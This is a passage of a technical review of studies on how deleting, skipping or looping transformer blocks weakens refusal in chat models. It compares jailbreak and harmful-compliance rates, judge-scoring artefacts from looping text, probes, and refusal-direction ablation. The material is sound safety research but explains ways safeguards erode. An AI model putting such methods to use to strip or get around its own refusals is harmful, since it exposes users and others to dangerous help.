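The same four models lost far more of their ability to call functions (write correctly formatted requests to other programs) and solve school mathematics problems. The next table gives the percentage of each original score that remained. The last two rows are corrected for chance.

| Ability | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
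| Mathematics | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Structured output (valid JSON) | 6 | 4 | 21 | 49 |
| Instruction following | 43 | 20 | 33 | 66 |
| Refusal | 39 | 37 | 29 | 64 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | −5 | 24 | 68 | 9 |

Without the correction for chance, the abilities broke down in nearly the same order in all four models, with an agreement score of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the correction, the score dropped to 0.62, and only the collapse of function calling and mathematics was consistent across models. The knowledge results are less reliable for Llama and OLMo, whose MMLU scores were barely above chance before pruning.

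Refusal probably scores better partly because its test is more lenient. A function call needs the right function name and arguments, and a mathematics problem needs the exact number. Refusal is scored against a list of phrases, so a model that can still produce a stock apology gets full credit even if the rest of its answer is useless.

Dhoka and colleagues chose the size of each cut so that the abilities would be damaged but still measurable. Removing four of Llama's 16 blocks had left five of the six abilities at chance, so they removed only two. Because they chose the cut sizes this way, they warn against comparing the amount of damage between models.

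In tests of lighter cuts, Qwen2.5 could do almost no mathematics or function calling after losing four of its 28 blocks. Llama with one block removed kept at least 75% of every score except mathematics, which fell to 35%. These scores are uncorrected, however, and can stay high even when most of the refusal behavior is lost. Llama also kept 75% of its balanced score after losing two blocks, although most of its refusal gap had gone.

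### Whether the position of the cut explains the loss

Llama 3.2 1B lost only late blocks, which are outside the safety layers, yet its refusal gap shrank by about 60% and its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell by at least 15 percentage points. This conflicts with the idea that removing blocks outside the safety layers leaves refusal largely intact.

This result is evidence against the idea that later blocks merely pass on a decision made earlier. It is weaker evidence against the idea that many blocks write similar refusal signals, so that losing a few makes little difference. However, two blocks are an eighth of this model, and each block may contribute more in a model with so few blocks.

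SmolLM2, the only model to lose an early block, kept the smallest share of its gap, as expected if early blocks matter more. But with 100 prompts of each kind, each gap has a margin of error of about ±0.12, so SmolLM2's 0.14 is not clearly lower than Llama's 0.26. SmolLM2 also lost a larger share of its blocks.

OLMo, like Llama, lost two of 16 blocks, but one of them was at the midpoint of the model, closer to the usual safety layers than either block that Llama lost. OLMo still kept 64% of its gap, compared with 39% for Llama.

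General damage to the model fits the pattern at least as well as the position of the cut does. OLMo kept the largest share of both its instruction-following ability and its refusal gap, and Llama came second on both. SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 ranked in the bottom two on both measures, but their order switched. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, especially when the cuts differ in size.

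Two explanations for the Llama result therefore remain. Either refusal depends on later blocks reading the refusal signal, or deleting any block damages the model in general, including its ability to refuse. Dhoka and colleagues measured only behaviour and did not run the probe that could help distinguish these explanations. They also made only one main cut in each model, so they did not compare equal-sized cuts inside and outside the safety layers.

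### Llama 3 8B cut from 32 to 24 blocks

Li and Harris mainly study models that skip blocks while running, but they include two permanently shortened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct for comparison. ShortGPT deletes eight of the 32 blocks, and LaCo merges blocks until 24 remain. The judge model WildGuard scored every answer. In the next table, the first five rows give the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and the last two give the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. Lower is better in every row.

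| Test | Full model | ShortGPT | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.3 | 73.2 | 25.9 |
| HarmBench | 3.8 | 70.4 | 20.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 8.3 | 60.4 | 41.7 |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.5 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0 | 87.0 | 62.9 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 4.4 | 76.8 | 46.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | 21.9 | 46.9 | 34.4 |

StrongREJECT and HarmBench contain direct requests for harmful content. The other three harmful sets contain jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The full model gave unsafe answers to about one in 300 StrongREJECT requests, and the ShortGPT version gave them to nearly three in four.

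By these scores, both shortened models complied with more harmful requests than the original model and also refused far more harmless ones.

The same models' scores on ordinary tasks show how badly the cuts had damaged them.

| Test | Full model | ShortGPT | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.0 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 69.3 | 46.4 | 42.5 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 57.9 | 34.1 | 33.9 |
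| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 72.0 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.4 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.4 | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 28.4 | 0 | 0 |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MBPP+ (writing code) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 78.3 | 14.5 | 22.5 |
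| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 21.4 | 4.3 | 7.1 |

MMLU scores fell close to the level of guessing, and the shortened models solved almost no mathematics problems and no coding problems. TruthfulQA scores, however, barely changed, so a developer who relied on them to check trustworthiness would have seen almost nothing wrong.

This much damage is surprising for a cut of this size. Liu and colleagues used ShortGPT to remove 11 blocks from Llama 3 8B, three more than Li and Harris did, and their model still scored 43.0 on MMLU. The two papers may have used different versions of the model, calibration texts or test settings. Li and Harris don't list the blocks they removed, so the discrepancy is hard to explain, and their results can't show whether removing safety layers does more harm than removing other layers.

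### Most of the unsafe answers were stuck in loops

The most serious problem with these safety scores is repetition. On the harmful WildJailbreak requests, 98% of the ShortGPT model's answers and 89% of the LaCo model's got stuck repeating themselves, compared with none of the full model's. The ShortGPT answers averaged 1,014 tokens, just under the limit of 1,024, while the full model's averaged 123.

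These figures give a minimum for the share of answers that were both unsafe and looping. With ShortGPT, 60.4% of answers were unsafe and only 2.1% did not loop, so at least 58.3% were unsafe and looped, which is nearly all of the unsafe answers. With LaCo, 41.7% of answers were unsafe, and at least 30.2% were unsafe and looped.

A looping answer can still do harm if the useful part comes before the repetition starts, and the paper doesn't report how much sensible text came first. Many of these answers were probably of little use, since the model could write no working code and answered few questions about a passage it was given, but the scores don't show whether they were.

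The false refusal rate is similarly doubtful. The ShortGPT model refused 77% of the harmless XSTest prompts but gave unsafe answers to 73% of the StrongREJECT requests, so it safely refused at most 27% of them. If both figures reflect real behaviour, the model refused harmless requests almost three times as often as harmful ones. The two sets contain different prompts, and XSTest's harmless ones are worded to sound alarming, but the full model handled both sets well. More likely, WildGuard classified some of the broken text as unsafe when the request was harmful and as a refusal when it was harmless.

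Looping also cancelled the computational savings from pruning. Each token took less computation, but the answers were so long that the ShortGPT version used 3.4 times as much computation per WildJailbreak request as the full model, and the LaCo version used 3.1 times as much.

These problems affect one comparison less than the rest. The ShortGPT and LaCo versions have the same number of blocks, similar scores on most tasks and nearly the same MMLU score. But on direct requests, the ShortGPT version gave unsafe answers 70.4% of the time on HarmBench and 73.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 20.8% and 25.9% for the LaCo version. The LaCo version also refused fewer harmless requests, so greater caution cannot explain its lower rates. On the three jailbreak sets the difference shrinks to between 19 and 24 percentage points. Merging may preserve more of whatever the model uses to recognise openly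 harmful requests. Alternatively, LaCo may have happened to leave more important blocks alone, or its slightly less repetitive text may have been easier for the judge to classify.

### How broken answers distort refusal scores

Suppose a pruned model receives 100 harmful requests and produces 30 clear refusals, 40 pieces of broken text and 30 coherent harmful answers. Its measured refusal rate depends on the scoring method.

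| Scoring method | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 30 refused, 70 complied |
| Search for harmful content | 30 unsafe, 70 safe |
| Three categories | 30 refused, 40 broken, 30 harmful |

The model looks dangerous under the first method and fairly safe under the second. Dhoka and colleagues used the first method and did not check whether the answers counted as compliance were harmful. Their pruned models refused 29–51% of unsafe prompts. The other 49–71% of answers contained no refusal phrase, but they could be useful instructions, harmless evasions or nonsense. Some may have been nonsense, since the pruned Llama produced readable JSON only 10% of the time when asked for structured data in that format, and the pruned Qwen2.5 only 16%. But prose is easier to produce than valid JSON, so these rates don't show how many of the answers to unsafe prompts were broken.

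*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta et al., 2024) reports the opposite distortion. Xu and colleagues removed individual weights from Llama 2 and from Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned model based on it, and used other models to score the output for toxicity and bias. As they removed more weights, perplexity rose sharply and the output seemed to become less harmful. With the crudest pruning method, measured toxicity fell almost to zero because the output was no longer recognisable English and the classifiers labelled it as harmless. Xu and colleagues also measured bias from the models' choices in question answering, and under the other pruning methods this bias stayed the same or grew.

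A third pattern appeared when Azizi and colleagues cut Qwen3-1.7B to half its blocks. The model seemed to refuse nearly every prompt, harmful or harmless. Badly damaged models have looked permissive, harmless or extremely cautious in different experiments, partly depending on how responses were scored.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used all three categories. The study removed between 10% and 50% of the individual weights, rather than whole blocks, from LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a chat model that accepts images and text. Its test set has 420 harmful inputs, each matched with a harmless one. The harm is in the text in 226 pairs, in the image in 150, and in writing within the image in 44. A judge model rated whether each answer refused and whether it made sense.

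| Weights removed | Genuine refusal | Incoherent answer | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Removing half the model's weights reduced harmful compliance from 61.0% to 56.1% and genuine refusals from 39.0% to 22.0%. Both rates fell because some answers became incoherent. Among coherent answers, the share that complied rose from 61% to 72%, so measuring only harmful compliance would make the pruned model look safer than the original.

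With up to 30% pruning, nearly all of the model's answers still made sense, and harmful compliance rose slightly, from 61.0% to 64.4%. That rise accounts for a little under half of the refusals lost at 30%, and incoherent answers account for the rest. A lightly pruned model may therefore be more dangerous than a heavily pruned one, even though its refusal rate is higher. The same could be true of models with blocks removed, but neither Dhoka and colleagues nor Li and Harris separate harmful compliance from incoherent answers in a way that would show it.

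LLaVA complied with most of the harmful inputs before pruning, so it had fewer refusals to lose than a well-trained chat model. The percentages are best read as an example of the scoring problem, since they don't estimate the effect of deleting blocks.

The decoding method may also affect measured refusal rates. Both depth-pruning experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that structurally pruned models (those with whole parts removed) almost never solved a task with a single greedy answer but often succeeded when given several tries. They conclude that compression makes good answers less likely but still possible, and that repetition at the end of an answer causes most failures. If this also applies to safety, a greedy test could miss both refusals that a shortened model can still produce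 and harmful answers that a user would get by asking again.

### Removing single weights instead of blocks

In 2024, researchers found that moderate pruning of single weights sometimes made chat models more resistant to harmful prompts. Von Rad and colleagues reported mixed results in 2026. They measured three aspects of safety in Llama 3.1 8B and several versions compressed with two weight-pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. The "2:4" versions remove two of every four neighbouring weights, a stricter pattern that lets some hardware run faster. Higher scores are better, and the combined score is relative to the original model.

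| Version | Refusal of misuse | Jailbreak resistance | Avoiding over-caution | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 100 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 77.9 | 91.0 | 61.5 | 100.7 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 80.1 | 87.1 | 63.0 | 100.9 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 95.7 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 99.1 |
| Depth-pruned to 16 blocks | 36.0 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 86.4 |
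| Width-pruned to about half size | 35.6 | 87.9 | 63.0 | 84.2 |

With half the weights removed, the models refused misuse less often, but small gains in the other two columns meant that the combined score still improved slightly. The jailbreak scores are the least trustworthy. When people checked the judge model's labels, they agreed with only eight of 13 on jailbreak answers, compared with all 13 on misuse answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the jailbreak score fell from 87.0 to 35.0 with half the weights removed, but only to 81.9 with the stricter 2:4 pattern, a difference that is hard to explain as a real effect of pruning.

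The depth-pruned model in this table, from NVIDIA, has a far lower misuse score than any weight-pruned version. The width-pruned model kept all its blocks and scored almost exactly the same, so deleting blocks is not an obvious cause. NVIDIA pruned both models before post-training, and it is unclear whether the versions von Rad and colleagues tested had received any chat training afterwards. If they had not, missing safety training could explain the low scores.

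A second benchmark, *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reports more consistent losses but does not measure refusal. The researchers pruned the weights of three chat models and averaged each model's scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. The average fell in all 18 pruned versions, from 64.0% to 53.9–61.4% for Gemma 1.1 7B, from 59.5% to 53.8–57.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55.2% to 51.6–54.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers left out structured pruning, which includes removing blocks, because it often causes a notable loss of performance unless the model is retrained.

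Individual scores in this benchmark may have the same problem as refusal scores. In one heavily pruned version of Llama, the fairness score rose from 36% to 72%, while the ethics score fell from 81% to 60% and the robustness score from 72% to 47%. von Rad and colleagues saw similar gains on a fairness test that pressures the model to prefer one social group. They suggest that the pruned models were simply worse at following the instruction to choose.

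Elluru and colleagues also used weight pruning to test whether the location of the damage matters. They first looked for the parts of LLaVA that most influence refusal. Apart from the component that connects the image system to the language model, the most influential were attention parts in blocks 13–16 and MLPs in blocks 17 and 19. The language model has 40 blocks, so these lie at a depth fraction of about 0.33–0.48, close to the depth of the safety layers in other models.

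They then removed half the weights from different sets of parts. Pruning the 30 most influential parts left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%, while pruning random sets of 30 left an average of 32.6%, so there was no sign that damaging the parts linked to refusal does more harm than damaging others. Pruning the 51 remaining parts lowered the rate to 27.7% and made 12.6% of answers incoherent, although this set was also larger. Removing half the weights in a part is milder than deleting it, and the original model was already weak at refusing. Even so, this experiment tests whether the location of the damage matters more directly than the comparison of four small models does, because it compares cuts of equal size in a single model.

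## What is lost when blocks are skipped or repeated fewer times at run time

Permanently deleting a block makes it hard to tell what the block contributed. Some language models instead vary their depth at run time by skipping blocks for some tokens or repeating a shared set of blocks fewer times. Their original weights stay intact, so a researcher can restore the missing computation, one block at a time if necessary, and see whether refusal returns. Li and Harris did this with models that skip blocks. Azizi and colleagues studied models that repeat blocks and compared them with ordinary models that had blocks deleted.

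### Skipping blocks token by token

FlexiDepth adds a router to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small trained network that decides for each token whether to run a block or skip it. A token that skips a block goes through a small trained adapter instead. FlexiDepth keeps the original weights frozen. According to *vSkipper* (2026), the released model can skip only the last 16 of its 32 blocks. These are blocks 16–31, counting from 0, so every token still runs all of this model's safety layers (6–12).

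*Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) measured FlexiDepth on 1,000 answers to everyday instructions and found that it ran 89% of its blocks on average, skipping only about 3.5 of 32.

*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) skips only the MLPs. The paper found that when a block's attention part changes its input a lot, its MLP tends to do so too, so the method uses the size of the attention change to decide whether to run the MLP.

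Both models solve nearly as many school mathematics problems as the full model, but they are much less safe. In this table, lower is better in every row except the last.

| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, unsafe answers | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% |
| JailbreakBench attacks, unsafe answers | 4.5% | 41.0% | 34.5% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, unsafe answers | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% |
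| HarmBench, unsafe answers | 3.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| StrongREJECT, unsafe answers | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts refused | 21.9% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| School mathematics, problems solved | 70.4% | 65.7% | 63.3% |

The damage is mostly to jailbreak resistance. FlexiDepth still gave safe answers to more than 98% of the direct requests in StrongREJECT.

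The FlexiDepth figures are more trustworthy than the DiffSkip ones because FlexiDepth rarely got stuck repeating itself. The WildJailbreak percentages fit a set of 96 requests, with 40 unsafe answers from FlexiDepth and 30 from DiffSkip. FlexiDepth looped on only 4 of the 96, so at least 36 of its unsafe answers did not loop. DiffSkip looped on 88, so at least 22 of its unsafe answers did. Looping also makes the ShortGPT and LaCo scores less reliable.

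Router-Tuning, a similar method that Li and Harris tested on Qwen2.5 7B, removed far more of the model's refusals. The version that skips whole blocks solved 72.0% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than the full model's 70.7%. But the share of direct requests that it answered unsafely rose from 4.4% to 81.1% on HarmBench and from 1.9% to 69.0% on StrongREJECT. Few of its WildJailbreak answers looped.

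### Putting the skipped blocks back

A chat model first reads the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run every block during the first phase, the second, or both.

| Phase with all blocks restored | WildJailbreak, unsafe | HarmBench, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe | XSTest, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.7% | 11.9% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
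| Writing the answer | 36.4% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 27.6% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 7.2% |

Restoring the blocks while the model processed the prompt removed most of the unsafe answers. Restoring them only while it generated the answer reduced unsafe answers slightly on WildJailbreak and not at all on the other two sets. This fits the evidence that chat models evaluate a request and determine whether to refuse it at the last few tokens of the prompt.

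Part of the improvement from restoring only the reading phase may come from general caution, because the model also refused more than a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts. Restoring both phases kept the improvement without this over-refusal, so the frozen weights still support refusal when all of them run.

Li and Harris then restored one block at a time. They number the blocks from 1, so FlexiDepth can skip blocks 17 to 32. Without any restoration, 50.0% of the answers in this test were unsafe. Li and Harris do not explain why this differs from the earlier 41.67%.

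| Block restored while reading the prompt | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 18th | 21.9% |
| 20th | 21.9% |
| 23rd | 46.9% |
| 32nd | 50.0% |

Restoring one block just past the middle of the model could more than halve the rate of unsafe answers, while restoring the last block made no difference. Restoring the 18th block only while the model wrote its answer left the rate at 50.0%. Some blocks made answers less safe when restored individually, so the number of blocks that run cannot alone explain the results. Small differences mean little, because the percentages would fit a sample of only 32 prompts, in which case restoring the 23rd block changed the number of unsafe answers by only one.

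The two most useful blocks in this table lie at depth fractions of 0.53 and 0.59, well after the safety layers of Llama 3 8B. If later blocks only carried forward a decision already made, restoring one of them should not have this large an effect.

### Harm that the model detects but does not act on

Li and Harris tested whether the skipped blocks help the model recognise harm by training a probe on the vectors after each block, at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probe by ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. The score after the 16th block was 0.946.

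That figure shows less about skipping than it seems to, because FlexiDepth never skips its first 16 blocks, so the vectors at that point are the same as in the full model. The result at the 20th block is more informative because skipping has begun by then. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still registered as dangerous there but got a harmful answer.

Switching a single later block on or off while the model read the prompt sometimes reversed the outcome. Skipping a block turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and block, and running a skipped block turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. In another 170 combinations, the model refused both before and after the change. A single late block therefore rarely decides the outcome alone, which is consistent with the earlier evidence of many small contributions to the refusal signal.

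### Models that repeat the same blocks

A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped model, applies one set of blocks several times to its own output:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

Here x is the input text, h(k) is the model's internal state after k loops, and f is the set of weights used in every loop. A final component, the readout, uses the last state to predict the next token. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops require less computation.

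*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters and normally run their blocks four times. Each size also has a "Thinking" version with extra training in written reasoning. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 blocks, so it makes 96 block passes in four loops and 48 in two. Huginn-0125, a looped model from another team, repeats only its middle section, usually about 32 times.

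Azizi and colleagues gave these models 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts at different loop counts. Their main measure besides the refusal gap is harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that receive real, on-topic help. Since shallow models often write broken text, they scored only the answers that passed their repetition filter. They also measured the effect in four ways:

- The model answers normally, up to a fixed length.
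- The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning and score only the answer that follows.
- They shorten each prompt's answers to the same length at every loop count.
- They generate no text, and compare the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a refusal.

The next table gives the results for normal answers.

| Model | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | School mathematics |
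|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| | 2 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 |
| | 1 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 |
| | 2 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 |
| | 1 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.800 |
| | 2 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 0.783 |
| | 1 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.517 |

With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its mathematics score, but its harmful compliance rate rose from 0.038 (10 answers) to 0.205 (53 answers). Of the answers to harmful prompts, 99% passed the filter for broken text, so broken text cannot explain the increase.

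The three methods that generate text gave very similar results at two or more loops. The method that does not generate text gave mixed results. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking preferred the complying sentence on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and on 77.0% after one loop, with almost no change on harmless prompts. Ouro-1.4B also shifted towards complying, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did not.

### Does refusal really go first?

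Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal disappears faster than any other ability they measured, but the evidence is weaker than the fivefold rise in harmful compliance suggests. Compliance rose from a very low rate, and at two loops Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 78% of its refusal gap, not far below the 89% for mathematics. At one loop, all three models kept a smaller share of their refusal gap than of their mathematics performance, but the difference was statistically clear in only one.

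The comparison also depends on the choice of mathematics test. Zhu and colleagues tested the same model on harder problems and found that going from four loops to two lowered its score from 71.6 to 59.7 (83% retained) on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, and from 46.3 to 25.0 (54% retained) on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Refusal therefore survived better than some kinds of reasoning. At two loops, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking retained 96% of its refusal gap and 81% of its AIME 2025 score.

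Running fewer loops does not always make a model less safe. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful answers from the two Ouro models without the Thinking training, averaged over four sets of requests.

| Model and prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain requests | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
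| Ouro-2.6B, plain requests | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

On plain requests, the smaller model was least safe at two loops and the larger one at one loop, but under jailbreaks both were safest at one loop. Azizi and colleagues found the opposite with fixed jailbreak wordings. The most effective wording raised harmful compliance in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to 71.7% at full depth and 83.0% at one loop.

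The scoring may explain some of this conflict. Wang and colleagues report no filter for broken text, and their classifier does not count vague answers as harmful, so a one-loop model too weak to write a useful answer would look safe. The other study's filter discarded 42% of Ouro-1.4B's one-loop answers to harmful prompts. The two studies also used different jailbreaks and mostly different versions of the models.

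Azizi and colleagues trained Huginn-0125 to refuse at its full depth of 32 loops, because the released model refuses poorly. The training carried over when the model ran a quarter of the loops, but not an eighth. Harmful compliance was 3.1% at both 32 and 16 loops, 4.0% at 8 and 19.4% at 4.

### Recognition outlasts refusal

A probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after a single loop. Its score in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was 0.986 after four loops and 0.967 after one, whereas the refusal gap fell from 0.827 to 0.133. The probe score also fell very little in the other two models.

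Zhu and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts separate better with more loops, which seems to conflict with the probe result. But they looked at a plot of the directions in which the vectors vary most, and a probe can find a distinction too faint to stand out in such a plot. The results can both be true if the distinction is present after one loop and later loops make it larger.

Later loops also change the refusal direction. Azizi and colleagues calculated the direction after one loop and after four, and compared the two using cosine similarity.

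| Model | Probe score after 1 loop | Cosine with the full-depth refusal direction | Share of refusal gap left after 1 loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.41 | 36% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.84 | 56% |

The model whose direction had settled furthest kept the most refusal, but the other two models do not follow that order. Suppressing the full-depth direction in Ouro-1.4B cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13%, so the model does depend on that direction to refuse.

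Adding the full-depth direction to the one-loop state had mixed results. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, it raised refusals from 32% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones, partly restoring the distinction between the two. In the other two models, refusals rose by similar amounts on both kinds of prompt. The missing direction is therefore at most part of what the shallow models lack.

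Both the skipping and looping experiments show that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The early computation that supports recognition was intact in both, since FlexiDepth runs every early block and even a one-loop Ouro model runs its whole stack once. So neither experiment shows whether a model would still recognize harmful requests if safety layers were removed.

### Cutting an ordinary model in the same way

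Azizi and colleagues also cut Qwen3-1.7B, the ordinary model that seemed to refuse nearly every prompt at half its depth, to seven of its 28 blocks. Its output at this depth helps explain the apparent caution. The paper's one example is a long string of word fragments, which the judge model labelled a refusal. The repetition filter missed it because random fragments rarely repeat, and 82% of the answers to harmful prompts at this depth passed the filter. The model had lost the ability to write, so its 95% refusal rate does not measure caution.

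Smaller cuts allow a fairer comparison. The researchers removed a few blocks from this model and from Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Model | Blocks left | Answers to harmful prompts that passed the filter | School mathematics | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 99.6% | 0.733 | 0.750 |
| | 27 | 98.1% | 0.633 | 0.731 |
| | 26 | 35.0% | 0.458 | 0.670 |
| | 24 | 14.2% | 0.058 | 0.443 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 100% | 0.667 | 0.540 |
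| | 27 | 72.3% | 0.342 | 0.437 |
| | 26 | 44.2% | 0.142 | 0.394 |

With two blocks removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 63% of its mathematics score and 89% of its refusal gap. Qwen2.5 1.5B kept 51% and 81% with one block removed. Mathematics declined before refusal in these ordinary models, as it did in the four models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned. In the looped models run for one loop, refusal declined first.

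The difference probably comes from how each model's readout was trained. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro to predict the next token after every loop, so if it stops early, the readout still receives the kind of vector it was trained on. An ordinary model's readout normally receives only the output of the last block. In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal direction at a quarter of the model's depth had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the final one, which suggests that the early vectors are organised quite differently.

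This also suggests why refusal is fragile in looped models. Pretraining teaches them to write at every loop count, but Azizi and colleagues argue that safety training happens at one loop count and does not carry over to lower ones. A model stopped early would then write fluently but without the refusal behavior it learned in safety training. This explanation also supports a proposed repair, training at random loop counts.

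### How far this applies to deleted blocks

Looped models are an imperfect substitute for shortened ones, because leaving out a loop removes one pass through every repeated block but still runs all the weights at least once, while deleting a block removes weights that nothing else in the model duplicates. Varying the number of loops also can't show whether early or late blocks matter more, because each loop contains both.

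FlexiDepth is closer to a shortened model, since it skips particular blocks in an ordinary one. But it adds a router and adapters, and training them on ordinary text may weaken refusal, much as further training on harmless conversations can. FlexiDepth's score on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations, rose from 69.3 to 73.0, and that of the block-skipping Qwen2.5 model rose from 71.2 to 76.8. Skipping computation alone would not normally improve a model, so the added training may have caused these gains.

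The restoration experiments cannot separate these causes. A token that runs a block it would otherwise have skipped also bypasses the adapter, so refusal might return because the block is back or because the adapter is bypassed. Skipping the same blocks without an adapter would help distinguish the two. Li and Harris tried something similar with their own safety-trained router, which can skip any of the 32 blocks. Removing its adapters raised unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 30.2% to 39.2%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 66.6% to 4.0%, so general damage could account for the extra unsafe answers.

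## Restoring and protecting refusal in a shortened model

FlexiDepth regained most of its refusals when researchers ran the skipped blocks again. A developer who has deleted blocks to save memory would lose that saving by restoring them. The alternatives are to train the shortened model, to train the full model to cope with missing blocks, or to choose the blocks differently. Only the first has direct evidence from depth-pruned chat models. Evidence on the other two comes mostly from models that vary their depth at run time or that lost parts smaller than a block.

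### Healing on the original model's answers

Dhoka and colleagues healed each of their four pruned models on answers from its own unpruned version. They built six pools of about 1,300 prompts each, covering structured output, function calling, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general instructions. The safety pool mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones. In the first four pools, the researchers kept only answers that passed a check, such as having the correct final number. They describe no such check for safety, so each pruned model learned from whatever answers its unpruned version gave, including any mistaken refusals.

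Low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices that adjust the output of a frozen weight matrix, were added to the attention part and MLP of every remaining block. The simplest mixture divided one million tokens equally among the six pools, so about 167,000 tokens came from the safety pool. Training took only 239 to 371 updates.

Healing on this mixture restored the balanced safety score to 96–104% of its original value in all four models. With 4.48 million tokens, the range was 97–102%. But the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B show that very different models can have similar balanced scores. The values marked "about" follow from the published balanced scores and benign refusal rates.

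| Version of Qwen2.5 1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 0.46 |
| Healed, equal pools | about 99% | 59% | about 0.40 |
| Healed, more data for the most damaged skills | about 68% | 9% | about 0.59 |
| Healed, no safety data | 50% | 6% | 0.44 |

With equal pools, Qwen copied its teacher's over-refusal and slightly exceeded it. Longer healing lowered benign refusals only to 52%.

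After healing without safety data, the model's balanced score reached 99% of the original's. But the healed model refused only half of the unsafe prompts, while the original refused nearly all of them. The pruned model had refused at most 51% before healing, so this training did little or nothing to raise that rate. The gap between refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts widened mainly because the model answered more harmless prompts.

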